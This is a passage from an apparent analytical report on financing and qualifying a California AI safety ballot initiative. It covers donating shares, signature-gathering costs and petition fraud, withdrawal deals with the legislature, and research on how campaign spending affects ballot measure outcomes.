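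| Sells the shares and gives the cash to the committee | About $12.6 million | About $7.4 million in tax, no deduction | Named in reports and on advertisements |
| Gives the shares to a 501(c)(4) group for the measure | $20 million | No tax on the gain, no deduction | Named as a donor in the group's California reports |
| Gives the shares to a public charity | At most $1 million a year | No tax on the gain, and a deduction worth up to about $7 million | May be named if the charity spends enough to register |
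| Gives the shares to a private foundation | Nothing | No tax on the gain, and a similar deduction over a longer period | Named in the foundation's public tax return |

To give the committee $20 million in cash, the employee would have to sell about $31.8 million of shares, assuming the gain is taxed at the top rates of 23.8 percent federal and 13.3 percent state. Giving shares to a 501(c)(4) group avoids this tax because the group can generally sell them without paying tax.

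The employee could also give the shares directly to the committee, but should first check its federal tax status, which is separate from its California registration. If it is a 501(c)(4) group, the result is the same as in the second row. If it is a political organization under section 527, tax law treats the gift as a sale and the employee owes tax on the gain. If it is neither, the employee could owe gift tax of about $2 million, based on a lifetime exemption of $15 million and a 40 percent rate.

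The charitable deduction does little to help fund the measure. If the charity spent the full $20 million on the campaign in one year, it would owe about $4.75 million in tax and endanger its exemption. A foundation that spent the money on the campaign would owe at least $4 million in tax. The employee generally could not deduct a gift earmarked for lobbying. The deduction may also take years to use, because in any one year it cannot exceed 30 percent of the donor's income for shares given to a public charity, or 20 percent for shares given to a private foundation.

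The best plan for this donor is probably to give most of the shares to a 501(c)(4) group and a smaller amount to a charity for research on the policy. The donor should transfer the shares early, because petition companies will want cash and the recipient may have to accept the same restriction that often keeps employees from selling for several months after a public offering.

### Restrictions that companies attach to gifts

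A nonprofit's total fundraising can overstate how much it can spend on a campaign. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given $40 million in total to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that advocates AI safeguards. The company barred the group from using the money to influence the election of any candidate. News outlets had widely assumed that the first $20 million would help pay for election advertisements. Anthropic disclosed the restriction on that $20 million only after a reporter asked about the campaign finance rules for government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

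Anthropic's announcement does not mention ballot measures. A ban on candidate spending would not by itself prevent Public First Action from supporting a ballot measure, but Anthropic also limited both gifts to the group's "public education and policy mission". The full terms determine whether that includes a ballot campaign. A campaign that hopes to use such money should get the donor's written permission before hiring anyone.

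If the terms allow it, a ballot measure could suit a 501(c)(4) group better than a congressional race. The group cannot make candidate politics its primary activity, which usually means spending less than half its money on it, according to Transformer. Money spent on a ballot measure does not count toward that limit.

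## Collecting the signatures and what it costs

For most California campaigns, the first large expense is collecting signatures. In 2026, a statute requires 546,651 signatures and an amendment requires 874,641. Both requirements will rise by about a fifth for 2028.

### The new thresholds

The new signature requirements will be 5 percent of the votes cast for governor in November 2026 for a statute and 8 percent for an amendment. The state has not yet certified that count, but the unofficial one allows a close estimate. *Heck of a Job, California!* (Geraghty, 2026) reports that California had counted 13,386,237 votes by November 17 and had about 127,840 ballots left. About 2 percent of 2022 voters skipped the governor's race. If the same share did so in 2026, a statute will need roughly 662,000 signatures and an amendment about 1.06 million.

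Measures that received a title soon after the election still have the old requirement. According to the California Secretary of State, a proposal to let voters choose several candidates for one office received its title on November 17, 2026 and needs only 546,651 signatures by May 17, 2027. An AI measure filed now would get its title too late for the old requirement. Another initiative, which received its title in April 2026, proposed cutting the requirements to 3.5 and 6 percent, according to the California Attorney General's *Initiative 26-0001* (2026), but campaigns for 2028 should plan on the current percentages.

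### Why campaigns aim for 110 percent

Counties first check only a random sample of a petition's signatures and project the number of valid ones from it. Justia's *California Code of Regulations* gives the example of a county that receives 24,034 signatures, checks 722 and finds 516 valid. Each signature checked represents about 33 on the petition, so the projection is about 17,200 valid signatures before any deduction for duplicates.

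Duplicates can lower a petition's valid count far more than other invalid signatures. If someone signs twice, the chance that a 3 percent sample contains both signatures is only about 0.03 × 0.03, or one in 1,100. Each pair found in the sample therefore represents about 1,100 pairs on the petition, and the state's formula subtracts that many signatures, so finding nine pairs would remove about 10,000.

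Campaigns commonly plan for officials to accept about 75 percent of signatures, a share called the validity rate. Officials reject signatures from people who are not registered, who have moved without updating their registration or who signed a sheet for the wrong county. The validity rate in the Justia example is 71 percent.

Aiming for 110 percent of the requirement mainly saves time, because a projection above that level avoids a full check. The target has little to do with the risk of an unlucky sample. With 800,000 signatures and a 75 percent validity rate, chance would usually change the projection by less than 1 percent of the requirement, leaving aside the effect of duplicates.

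Two measures from 2026 show how little time there can be to check signatures before the ballot deadline, which was June 25 that year. Counties had until June 24 to finish sampling signatures for an initiative on audits of new taxes (California Secretary of State, 2026). That initiative reached the ballot. According to *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26140* (Hackeling, 2026), the state did not order a sample for the University of California home loan measure until May 21. The counties had 30 working days, which ran into July, so the measure could have missed the 2026 ballot even without the full check that followed.

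### How the petition industry works

A campaign usually hires a petition firm, which promises a number of signatures by a certain date. The firm often subcontracts to regional coordinators, who recruit circulators, the people who ask voters to sign. Each level adds a margin. In a 2020 drive for a criminal sentencing measure, one firm received 96.7 percent of the money spent on signatures, according to Ballotpedia (2019).

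Most circulators are paid for each signature and carry petitions for several measures at once. They have a reason to start with the one that pays best, so a campaign offering $8 can fall behind when a rival offers $12. Prices tend to rise in the spring as deadlines approach. Wolffe's *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules* reports that 44 initiatives were active in California in December 2025, five of them on AI. Many never had a paid drive, but the well-funded ones competed for the same circulators.

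Petition firms do not need to care about the policy. One petition executive, Paparella, told Capitol Weekly, a publication on California politics, that the job was "just to put it on the ballot". A campaign with a complicated AI measure should therefore write a short, accurate script for circulators and check that they use it. Since 2020, campaigns have had to name their top funders on the petition or on a sheet shown with it, so voters may ask why an AI company's employees are paying for the campaign.

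The campaign should also check signatures against the voter file every week. If only 55 percent of one crew's signatures are valid, the campaign can stop paying that crew and still have time to replace the bad signatures.

### What signatures have cost since 2010

Ballotpedia's *California ballot initiative petition signature costs* divides what each campaign spent on its petition by the number of signatures the state required. The table gives simple averages of those figures, including a few for popular referendums.

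| Election year | Measures listed | Average cost per required signature | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | $3.52 | $2.27–$5.23 |
| 2012 | 13 | $3.82 | $1.18–$10.86 |
| 2014 | 4 | $3.92 | $3.35–$5.22 |
| 2016 | 15 | $6.20 | $2.72–$11.31 |
| 2018 | 8 | $6.07 | $3.58–$8.78 |
| 2020 | 4 | $7.08 | $5.59–$10.37 |
| 2022 | 6 | $16.18 | $10.40–$21.98 |
| 2024 | 5 | $15.08 | $13.59–$18.19 |

These figures are higher than the price of a single signature because campaigns have to collect more signatures than the state requires. If 75 percent of signatures are valid and a campaign aims for 110 percent of the required number of valid signatures, it collects about 1.47 signatures for each one required. Winger (2026), in *New York Times Story on Paid Petitioners*, cites the newspaper's report that a single signature cost $15 in California in 2026. That would come to about $22 per required signature,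 as much as the most expensive drive in the table. Griffiths (2026), in *California Is Spending More on Ballot Measures Than the Rest of America*, describes 2026 signature costs as a record.

Inflation explains only a small part of the increase. Consumer prices rose about 44 percent between 2010 and 2024, which would have raised the 2010 average to about $5.

A crowded ballot does not explain the increase well either. The 15 measures of 2016 needed more than seven million signatures in total, while the five of 2024 needed about 2.8 million, and each signature cost more than twice as much in 2024. The comparison leaves out drives that failed, but it suggests that competition affects prices more within a single season than over the whole period.

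Costs rose similarly in the rest of the country. The national average cost per required signature went from $5.63 in 2016 to $14.87 in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measures cost per required signatures analysis*, so the causes are probably not specific to California. The most likely causes are a shortage of circulators after the pandemic and more sponsors who can afford to outbid each other. Neither gives donors much reason to expect prices to return to 2018 levels.

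### A budget for 2028

The table below assumes a 110 percent target and a 75 percent validity rate. The low price, $7 per signature collected, matches the cheapest drive of 2022. The middle price, $10, is close to the 2024 average, and the high price, $15, is the one reported for 2026.

| Measure | Valid signatures required | Signatures to collect | At $7 | At $10 | At $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
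| Statute, 2026 | 546,651 | 802,000 | $5.6 million | $8.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Amendment, 2026 | 874,641 | 1,283,000 | $9.0 million | $12.8 million | $19.2 million |
| Statute, 2028 (estimate) | 662,000 | 971,000 | $6.8 million | $9.7 million | $14.6 million |
| Amendment, 2028 (estimate) | 1,060,000 | 1,555,000 | $10.9 million | $15.5 million | $23.3 million |

The middle estimate for a 2026 statute is consistent with the costs of the four 2024 measures that had the same requirement, which ranged from $7.4 million to $9.9 million. The high estimates may still be too low, because the $15 may have been only what circulators received, in which case the campaigns also paid the firms' own charges.

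If the validity rate fell from 75 to 65 percent, a 2028 statute would need about 149,000 more signatures, which would add $1.5 million at the middle price. Checking signatures during the drive costs much less than that.

A donor planning a 2028 statute should have about $15 million available for signatures and hope to spend $10 million. A constitutional amendment would cost about $6 million more at the middle price. The extra money is hard to justify for most AI measures, because California already protects a statute passed by initiative from the legislature. An amendment makes sense mainly if the state constitution would otherwise block the policy.

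### What a late start does to the price

A campaign for a 2028 statute would need to collect about 5,400 signatures a day if it used the full 180 days. With only the 66 days that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had left, it would need about 14,700 a day and have to pay enough to draw circulators away from other petitions.

Proposition 30, a 2012 tax increase backed by Governor Jerry Brown, is the best example of the cost of starting late. Brown merged it with a rival measure that March, leaving only weeks to collect signatures. The campaign paid $10.86 per required signature, compared with a median of $2.90 for drives that year. If a late start raised that price from $10 to $15, qualifying a 2028 statute would cost almost $5 million more.

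A signature drive that seems to start fast can still be too slow. A 2026 amendment on the right to hire an attorney reached a quarter of its requirement 54 days after it received its title, according to the California Secretary of State. At that pace it would have had about 730,000 of the 874,641 signatures it needed after 180 days, and it failed in July.

### Meyer v. Grant and limits on paying circulators

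States cannot reduce these costs by banning paid circulators. In the 1980s Colorado made it a felony to pay them. A group that wanted to deregulate trucking through a constitutional amendment sued, arguing that it could not collect the required 46,737 signatures in six months without paid help.

In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Colorado's ban on paying petition circulators. It held that asking someone to sign a petition involves "core political speech", because the circulator has to explain the proposal and why it matters. The ban left campaigns with fewer people to speak for them and made measures less likely to reach the ballot and become a subject of public debate.

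Colorado argued that the ban showed whether a measure had grassroots support and that it protected petitions from fraud. The Court answered that the signature requirement already tested support and that other laws punished forgery. It also saw no reason to assume that professionals were more likely than volunteers to accept false signatures. In 1999 the Court struck down further Colorado rules, including requirements that circulators be registered voters and wear name badges.

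The Supreme Court has not decided whether a state may ban payment per signature and require hourly wages instead. Federal appeals courts upheld such bans in North Dakota in 2001 and Oregon in 2006, but another court struck down Ohio's in 2008. The court that upheld Oregon's ban also covers California, so a similar California law would probably survive a challenge.

California's legislature has several times passed bills to ban paying circulators per signature. Governor Brown vetoed them in 2011 and 2018, and Governor Newsom did so in 2019 and 2021, arguing that a ban could make it too expensive to qualify a measure. Legislators have also tried to favor volunteers, with a 2019 bill that, according to the legislative database LegiPlex, would have had officials separately count signatures collected by unpaid people.

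A new governor could sign a ban on paying circulators per signature before circulation for the 2028 ballot begins. Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure signature costs, 2026* lists such bans among the rules that can raise costs, since paying per signature is probably an efficient way to run a drive. Under hourly pay, the campaign rather than the circulator would bear the cost of a slow day. A petition contract should therefore specify what happens to the price if the law changes.

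### Fraud and disqualification

Paying circulators per signature gives them a reason to invent names. In 2018, Los Angeles prosecutors charged nine people with offering homeless people cash and cigarettes to sign false names on petitions and voter registration forms. Officials can reject forged signatures without rejecting the whole petition, but a campaign that has paid for too many forgeries may not have time to replace them.

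Forgery did more damage in Michigan in 2022, where election officials found at least 68,000 invalid signatures from 36 circulators. Five of the ten Republicans running for governor lost their places on the primary ballot, which could happen to candidates even if they hadn't known about the forgery. Those were candidate petitions, but initiative campaigns hire from the same workforce.

A campaign can also lose genuine signatures because of paperwork. In 2024 supporters of an abortion rights amendment in Arkansas handed in more than 100,000 signatures, about 10,000 more than required. The state rejected the petition because the group had not filed the right statement about training its paid circulators. The state Supreme Court upheld the rejection by four votes to three. Volunteers had collected most of the signatures, but not enough to qualify without the paid ones. Arkansas and several other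 states have since tightened their rules on circulators.

### Paying to block a petition

A petition's opponents can also spend money to stop it. In a notorious example from Ohio, the legislature passed a bailout in 2019 for two nuclear plants that had belonged to a subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy, and critics of the law tried to force a referendum on it. A campaign for the law, funded by FirstEnergy, hired petition firms to keep them from working for the other side, paid people to confront circulators in the street, and offered some circulators money to quit. The petition fell about 45,000 signatures short. Federal prosecutors later showed that the campaign was part of a bribery scheme, and a jury convicted the speaker of the Ohio House in 2023.

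An AI company could legally do much of this. It could file a rival measure and pay more per signature, which would raise the price for everyone and give the company a measure of its own to put on the ballot. Opponents of the 2026 billionaire tax qualified two competing initiatives, although the tax also reached the ballot. The company could also run advertisements urging people not to sign. In California, voters who have already signed can withdraw their signatures in writing before the petition is filed.

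A campaign can protect itself by contracting with more than one firm before it announces the measure, on terms that bar those firms from working for the opposition. It can also collect most of its signatures in the autumn, before opponents have organized. Neither works well if the money arrives late, so donors should firmly commit the whole signature budget before circulation starts.

### Volunteer drives

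Volunteer drives in California almost never collect enough signatures in the 180 days allowed, according to the Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?* Among the farm animal measures, Proposition 2 in 2008 came closest to an all-volunteer drive. It relied heavily on Humane Society volunteers and cost $0.96 per required signature. The Proposition 12 campaign paid $6.01 per required signature in 2018.

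The best recent example of a volunteer drive is from Michigan, where a new group called Voters Not Politicians collected more than 425,000 signatures in about four months in 2017 without paying circulators. Its amendment to take redistricting away from politicians passed the next year with 61 percent of the vote. Michigan has about a quarter of California's population, so the group collected far more signatures per resident than a 2028 statute in California would need.

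Suppose a volunteer collects ten signatures an hour. Collecting enough for a 2028 statute would then take about 97,000 hours, or 180 people working three hours every day for six months. A large union or the Humane Society might find that many volunteers. AI safety groups have few members in California outside the Bay Area, and most volunteers give only a few weekends.

A drive that mixes volunteers with paid circulators is more realistic. If volunteers collected a tenth of the signatures, the campaign would save about $1 million at the middle price. Volunteers can also explain an unfamiliar subject better than a paid circulator carrying six petitions, and the campaign can ask them to canvass again before the vote. The campaign should still budget to pay for every signature, because it won't know until late in the drive how many the volunteers will deliver.

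## Using a measure to bargain with the legislature

Once a California initiative has enough valid signatures, its proponents can still avoid the cost of an election by withdrawing it in exchange for a bill they like. Legislators who fear the initiative sometimes agree to pass one. Ballotpedia counts 19 initiatives withdrawn this way since 2014, five of them in 2026.

### The withdrawal rule of 2014

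Before 2014, proponents could withdraw an initiative only until they handed in their petitions. After that it went to the voters, even if the proponents had found a mistake in it or the legislature had passed a good law on the same subject. Bargaining therefore had to finish in the spring, before anyone knew whether the measure would qualify. In May 2014 a hospital workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, dropped two initiatives on hospital charges and executive pay. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals and union make deal to avoid ballot measure fight* (2014), most of the state's hospitals in return accepted a code of conduct that might make it easier for the union to organize their workers.

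In September 2014, Governor Brown signed SB 1253, the Ballot Initiative Transparency Act. The act lets proponents withdraw an initiative until it formally qualifies (LegiScan, *SB 1253*, 2014). Initiatives for a November election always qualify in late June. By then, counties have usually checked the signatures, so legislators know which initiatives they face. They are also in session and can pass a bill.

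Proponents don't want to withdraw an initiative before the bill is law, and legislators don't want to pass the bill while the initiative could still go ahead. The current rule, published by FindLaw, solves this by letting proponents file a notice of withdrawal that takes effect only if a particular version of a bill becomes law before the initiative qualifies. If legislators then amend that version, the notice lapses. The 2014 act required all the proponents to sign a withdrawal, but a majority can now withdraw a measure after filing the petitions, so two of three proponents could do so over the third's objection.

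Since 2016 the state constitution has required legislators to publish a bill in its final form 72 hours before they pass it, except in an emergency. A bill meant to replace a 2028 initiative should therefore be final by Monday, June 26, three days before the last day to withdraw the initiative.

Proponents may withdraw an initiative in exchange for a law, but not for money. SB 1253 made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, for a proponent to seek or accept anything of value for withdrawing an initiative after filing the petitions. If an AI company offered a donation to a proponent's nonprofit as part of a deal, the proponent would need advice from a criminal lawyer before discussing it.

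### Privacy and soda taxes in 2018

The best-known bargain produced the California Consumer Privacy Act. Alastair Mactaggart spent about $3 million on a privacy initiative and collected more than 600,000 signatures, well above the 365,880 he needed. That spring the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, made privacy a popular cause. A substitute bill in the legislature would take effect only if Mactaggart withdrew his initiative. Legislators passed it unanimously on June 28, the last day for withdrawal, and Brown signed it within hours.

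Mactaggart's initiative would have let consumers sue over any violation, but he accepted a law that allowed suits only over certain data breaches. The law also gave people the right to have companies delete their data, which the initiative had not included. Technology companies could lobby to change the law by ordinary bill, whereas amending the initiative would have required a 70 percent vote of each house. Two years later, Mactaggart took Proposition 24 to the voters.

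In the same week, the beverage industry won a very different deal. Soda companies had put more than $7 million into an initiative to require a two-thirds vote for all local tax increases. Their real aim was to stop local soda taxes, but the measure would also have made it much harder for cities to pay for police, firefighters and libraries. The companies withdrew it after legislators agreed to ban new soda taxes until 2031. Brown signed the ban but called the initiative an "abomination", according to CalMatters' *Last-minute deal-making on measures*.

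In 2023 a state appeals court struck down the penalty that had kept many cities from defying the ban on new soda taxes, and in 2024 voters in Santa Cruz passed a soda tax. Even so, the companies had kept new soda taxes out of California for six years, for much less than a statewide campaign would have cost them.

### Workers' lawsuits in 2024

California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 lets workers sue employers on the state's behalf for labor law violations and keep part of the penalties. Business groups qualified an initiative for the 2024 ballot that would have repealed it. Unions wanted to keep the law but faced an expensive campaign that could have ended in its repeal.

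The two sides settled in June. Workers kept the right to sue, and their share of the penalties rose from 25 to 35 percent. Employers that took reasonable steps to follow the law before a claim now pay at most 15 percent of the usual penalty. The changes applied to claims filed from June 19, the day after Governor Newsom announced the deal, and this early date prevented a rush of lawsuits under the old rules.

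Twelve initiatives qualified that year and proponents withdrew six, according to Ballotpedia. One of the six would have required a personal finance course for high school graduation, and its sponsor withdrew it after the legislature passed the requirement. This may be the closest precedent for AI safety donors, because the philanthropist who paid for the campaign had no business interest in the result. The comparison is limited, though, because no rich industry opposed the requirement.

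### The deals of June 2026

Proponents reached three deals in June 2026 and failed to reach a fourth.

| Initiative | What its sponsors got for withdrawing it |
|---|---|
| Uber: limits on lawyers' fees and medical costs in car crash cases | A cap on some medical costs, only for crashes in ride-hailing cars |
| Trial lawyers: more liability for Uber over sexual misconduct | Yearly background checks on drivers, with stricter standards |
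| Hospital workers' union: a $450,000 cap on executive pay | Hospitals withdrew an initiative to restrict unions' political spending |
| Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association: limits on property transfer taxes and a two-thirds vote for more local taxes | The legislature put a narrower amendment on the ballot, with the two-thirds vote but no limit on transfer taxes |
| Hospital workers' union: a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires | No deal, so it went to the voters |

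CalMatters (2026) reported that Uber had set aside $78 million for its campaign and the trial lawyers had raised about $77 million. Each side feared the other's initiative, and settling let them keep much of that money. The hospitals and the union were in a similar position. AI companies could do the same by qualifying a measure that safety donors would strongly oppose, then offering to withdraw it if the donors withdrew theirs.

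A donor should care who the proponent is, as the taxpayers' association's campaign shows. Real estate investors and a business coalition had paid for much of it, mainly because they wanted lower transfer taxes. In the last week the coalition endorsed a compromise bill on those taxes, and the heads of three real estate firms said they were ready to spend at least $10 million against the initiative if the association went ahead (CalMatters, 2026). The association's president, Jon Coupal, replied that his group was "the ultimate decider". He then accepted a deal that included a policy his group had wanted for years but nothing for the investors on transfer taxes. A donor who wants a say in any bargain should agree on acceptable terms with the proponents before paying for signatures.

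The union behind California's billionaire tax reported more than 1.5 million signatures and had spent around $31 million to qualify the measure, according to Greene (2026), in *Controversial Billionaire Tax Will Appear on California Ballot This Fall*. It offered to withdraw the initiative if Newsom backed a 2 percent tax. He refused because he opposed any state wealth tax and thought opponents could win. In November, voters rejected the tax by 52.8 percent to 47.2, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*.

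### What makes a threat credible

Signatures matter most, because legislators have little reason to bargain over a measure that may never qualify. Legislators and companies also have to believe that the sponsors will take the measure to a vote and might win.

Good polls help, but a measure can have leverage without them if passing it would do enough damage. Public polls suggested that the initiative from the taxpayers' association would probably lose. Legislators and unions still wanted a deal because the initiative could have cost local governments billions of dollars a year and voters were worried about the cost of living.

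The sponsors also need money for the campaign. If a donor pays for signatures and has nothing left for advertising, opponents can wait instead of bargaining. The hospital workers' union has solved part of this problem through its reputation. It has spent $120 million on 48 state and local initiatives since 2012, or about $2.5 million each, according to LAist's *California unions, hospitals strike deal* (2026). Most failed or never reached a vote, but opponents know the union will go to the ballot and try again if it loses. Its local wage initiatives eventually led to a state law setting a $25 minimum wage for health workers. AI safety donors have no such record, so they would need to show opponents that they have already committed money to the campaign.

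Finally, the other side has to prefer the bill to the risk that the initiative passes. This was an easy choice for the unions in 2024, because the deal kept most of a law that the initiative would have repealed.

### Comparing a deal with a vote

Suppose that in June 2028 an AI safety campaign has qualified an initiative, and the legislature offers a weaker bill. The donors would pay up to $200 million to have the full initiative in force, and they value the bill at 60 percent of that. They have already paid for the signatures, so that money should not affect the choice.

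Assume the initiative has a 47 percent chance of passing, the recent average for California initiatives. The campaign would cost another $50 million. A loss would do a further $20 million of damage because legislators would take the issue less seriously. The initiative would keep 90 percent of its value on average after lawsuits, while the bill would keep 75 percent because companies could lobby the legislature to weaken it.

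| | Accept the bill | Go to the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value when it becomes law | $120 million | $200 million |
| Share of the value that lasts | 75% | 90% |
| Chance of becoming law | 100% | 47% |
| Expected benefit | $90 million | $84.6 million |
| Further spending | $1 million | $50 million |
| Expected damage from a loss | None | $10.6 million |
| Net value | $89 million | $24 million |

The expected benefits are almost the same, so the deal is better mainly because it saves the cost of the campaign. Going to the vote would be better only if the initiative had at least about an 80 percent chance of passing. At 47 percent, the donors should accept even a bill worth about $33 million to them, a sixth of the full initiative's value. At 65 percent, they should accept only a bill worth at least about $81 million.

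The companies can do a similar calculation. Suppose the initiative would cost them $500 million, the bill $300 million and an opposition campaign $100 million. If they think the initiative has a 47 percent chance of passing, fighting it at the ballot would cost them $335 million on average, and they should prefer the bill. If they conclude from polls that the chance is 20 percent, the average falls to $200 million, and they should refuse the bill. In this example, the donors lose their leverage once the companies think the initiative's chance of passing is below 40 percent.

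The credibility of the donors' threat also depends on the cost of their own campaign. If the campaign cost $80 million instead of $50 million, going to the vote would have a net value of minus $6 million, and the companies could reasonably treat the threat as a bluff.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the value of a safety law is much harder to estimate than the cost of a campaign. The example also leaves out the chance to try again later, as Mactaggart did after his deal. Donors should be reluctant to give up that chance in a deal. The hospital workers' union accepted a ten-year halt to local minimum wage measures as part of its wage deal, and ten years would be a very long time for AI policy.

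### Asking for more than the real aim

Sponsors who file a stronger initiative than they need can make concessions and still get what they want. Uber's initiative would have covered all car crash victims, and the company settled for a limit on cases involving its own industry. An AI safety campaign that mainly wants independent audits could file a text that also lets an agency delay dangerous models, then accept a bill on audits alone.

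The danger is that the sponsors cannot scale the text back if the talks fail. The hospital workers' union was willing to accept a 2 percent tax in June, but in November it had to defend the 5 percent rate in its initiative. By then opponents had also qualified Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. The union ended up further from a wealth tax than when it started, because voters narrowly approved Proposition 42 and only another ballot measure can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

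A 2 percent initiative might have lost too, since many opponents objected to any wealth tax. Still, a strong measure probably helps only if its sponsors want it to pass as written and have polled it against the opposition's best arguments. For AI, a broad ban on training new models might frighten companies into talks, but it could also unite them against the measure and drive away moderate supporters.

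### The children's AI measure as a test

The initiative that OpenAI and Common Sense Media shelved in February 2026 gave its sponsors little leverage over the legislature. They had not qualified it for the ballot, and OpenAI's reported $10 million would have paid for little beyond gathering signatures. Its text was also weaker than many legislators wanted. Those legislators might have feared that it would lock in weak rules, but that fear would have been a reason to oppose it rather than to give its sponsors a stronger law.

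The timing also suggests that the threat did little. The legislature passed SB 1119 in late August, two months after the sponsors' last chance to withdraw the initiative in exchange for a bill. Legislators had also restored the right to sue that the sponsors had given up. Common Sense Media had planned a new bill from the start. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the group hoped to pass one quickly in 2026.

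There is better evidence that the initiative gave legislators a draft to work from. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was still citing the initiative's framework in July, long after the threat of a vote had ended. A published text can evidently help legislators even if no one signs a petition for it, and it costs far less than a signature drive.

The threat of a ballot measure may also have influenced OpenAI. Some advocates told LAist that the company sought a compromise because it feared the strict limits in Common Sense Media's first initiative. John Bennett thought OpenAI instead wanted rules that legislators would find hard to strengthen. In August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, but the families' lawsuits gave it another reason to look cooperative.

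### Private deals and public scrutiny

Critics object that these bargains let a few people write laws in private and leave everyone else no time to read them. In June 2026 the outline of the local tax deal emerged only a few hours before the 5 p.m. deadline. The 72-hour rule did not prevent this, because it covers bills and the deal involved a constitutional amendment. Some deals stay private afterward. In 2014 three labor organizations called the hospital agreement "an act of treason" and criticized the union for refusing to release the details, KQED reported.

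John Matsusaka, who studies initiatives, argues that laws should not be bargaining chips. People who sign a petition reasonably expect a chance to vote on the measure. SB 1253 requires petitions to state that the proponents may withdraw it, but few people are likely to read that notice on the street.

Bargaining lets the legislature's lawyers and committees fix drafting errors after the initiative's own text is final. One stated purpose of SB 1253 was to help people find and correct flaws before an initiative reaches the ballot. In *Ballot Initiative Transparency Act Heads to Governor*, the League of Women Voters of California also praised the chance to find legislative solutions instead of "costly and divisive campaigns".

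This reply is strongest when the bargaining starts early. Legislators wrote the 2018 privacy bill in about a week, then had to pass another bill to fix its errors before that summer's session ended. An AI safety campaign could avoid much of this by publishing a proposed bill when it files its initiative in 2027. Researchers, companies and other safety groups would then have months to find mistakes before the June deadline.

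## What campaign money buys for and against a measure

If bargaining fails, the sponsors have to win the vote. Most research since 2005 has found that money helps both sides, usually by a few percentage points. Many people in politics, however, believe that money can defeat a measure but not pass one. If they were right, AI safety donors would have little reason to pay for advertising, and AI companies could block almost any measure they disliked.

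### Where the claim came from

Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s compared each side's spending with the election result. They repeatedly found that measures tended to fail when opponents spent heavily, while heavy spending by supporters made little difference. One 1998 book concluded that "money spent by proponents in this arena is largely wasted" (quoted in Stratmann 2005, *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns*).

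The best-known evidence comes from the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber, who traced every contribution over $250 for or against 31 California initiatives between 1988 and 1990. *How Interest Groups Use the Initiative Process in California*, the Public Policy Institute of California's 1998 summary of her work, reports that economic groups such as the insurance and tobacco industries gave $99 million, 78 percent of it against measures. Citizen groups gave $33 million, 88 percent of it in favor. Voters passed 60 percent of the measures citizen groups supported but only 22 percent of those economic groups supported. In her 1999 book *The Populist Paradox*, Gerber rejected the idea that business interests buy laws at the ballot.

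Her figures are better news for AI safety donors than the common claim. Measures that citizen groups supported and economic groups opposed passed 64 percent of the time. Of the 31 initiatives that economic groups opposed, 58 percent failed, about the same as the 57 percent failure rate for California initiatives between 1976 and 2004. Business opposition made no obvious difference, though the sample is too small to be sure.

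### How useful spending can look wasted

The early comparisons were seriously flawed because supporters do not spend at random. They can save their money when a measure is far ahead in the polls, and they spend heavily to rescue one that is in trouble.

Suppose that every $10 million from supporters adds two points to the yes vote. The table shows four invented measures.

| Measure | Yes vote without supporters' spending | Supporters spend | Actual yes vote |
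|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | $5 million | 59% |
| B | 54% | $10 million | 56% |
| C | 47% | $20 million | 51% |
| D | 42% | $30 million | 48% |

The money helped every measure and turned measure C from a loss into a win. But a researcher cannot observe the second column. In the other columns, the yes vote falls from 59 to 48 percent as spending rises from $5 million to $30 million, so the money looks useless or even harmful.

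Real supporters behave much like the invented ones. *Financing Direct Democracy* (De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2011) compared early polls on 34 California initiatives with each side's later spending. Supporters spent about $250,000 more for each point closer the race was. Opponents' spending had no clear link to the early polls, so the older studies probably measured the effect of opponents' spending more accurately than that of supporters' spending.

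Many of those studies also mixed citizen initiatives with measures the legislature had put on the ballot. Legislative measures usually pass with hardly any campaign, so including them makes supporters' money look even less useful than it is.

### Television ads and neighboring counties

Researchers can avoid the flaw by comparing different parts of a state, since a campaign may buy many ads in one television market and few in another while the measure stays the same. Stratmann (2006), in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition*, did this for California measures from 2000 to 2004. He adjusted for each measure's overall popularity and each county's general tendency to vote yes, then tested whether a measure did better where its supporters advertised more. He found that supporters' ads worked at least as well as opponents'.

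Advertising had modest effects on the 18 measures covered in Stratmann's 2005 article. *How Much Does Money Matter in a Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, 2005), a commentary on that article, reports that 100 extra ads for a measure raised a county's yes vote by 1.2 points, while 100 extra ads against lowered it by 0.6 points. The average county saw 428 ads for a measure and 190 against, so supporters had to buy nearly a quarter more ads to gain about a point.

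De Figueiredo also points out a weakness in the method. A Republican county may like tax cuts and dislike tax increases, so its tendency to vote yes can vary from measure to measure. If campaigns advertise most where voters already lean their way, the ads will look more effective than they are. Stratmann tested liberal and conservative measures separately and got similar results, but those labels do not fit every subject.

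In *Ballot measures, political advertising and contribution caps*, Aspuru and Navarro (2023) reduce this problem by using television markets that cross state lines. Mono County, in eastern California, gets its television from Reno, Nevada. Campaigns buy few ads about California measures in the Reno market because most viewers there cannot vote on them. Voters in the next county may see many more ads, for reasons that have little to do with their politics.

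In an early draft, Aspuru and Navarro apply this comparison to the 50 American measures with the most television ads from 2010 to 2020. Running 1,000 more ads than the other side improved a campaign's margin by about one percentage point, or half a point of the vote. Per ad, that is less than a twentieth of Stratmann's estimate. These measures were very heavily advertised, and a voter who has already seen an ad thirty times is unlikely to change sides after seeing it again.

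The draft's findings also differ from Stratmann's on which side gains more from an ad. In the border counties, an ad against a measure had about twice the effect of an ad for it, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the difference. Across all counties, the two effects were almost the same.

### Using an industry's stake to predict spending

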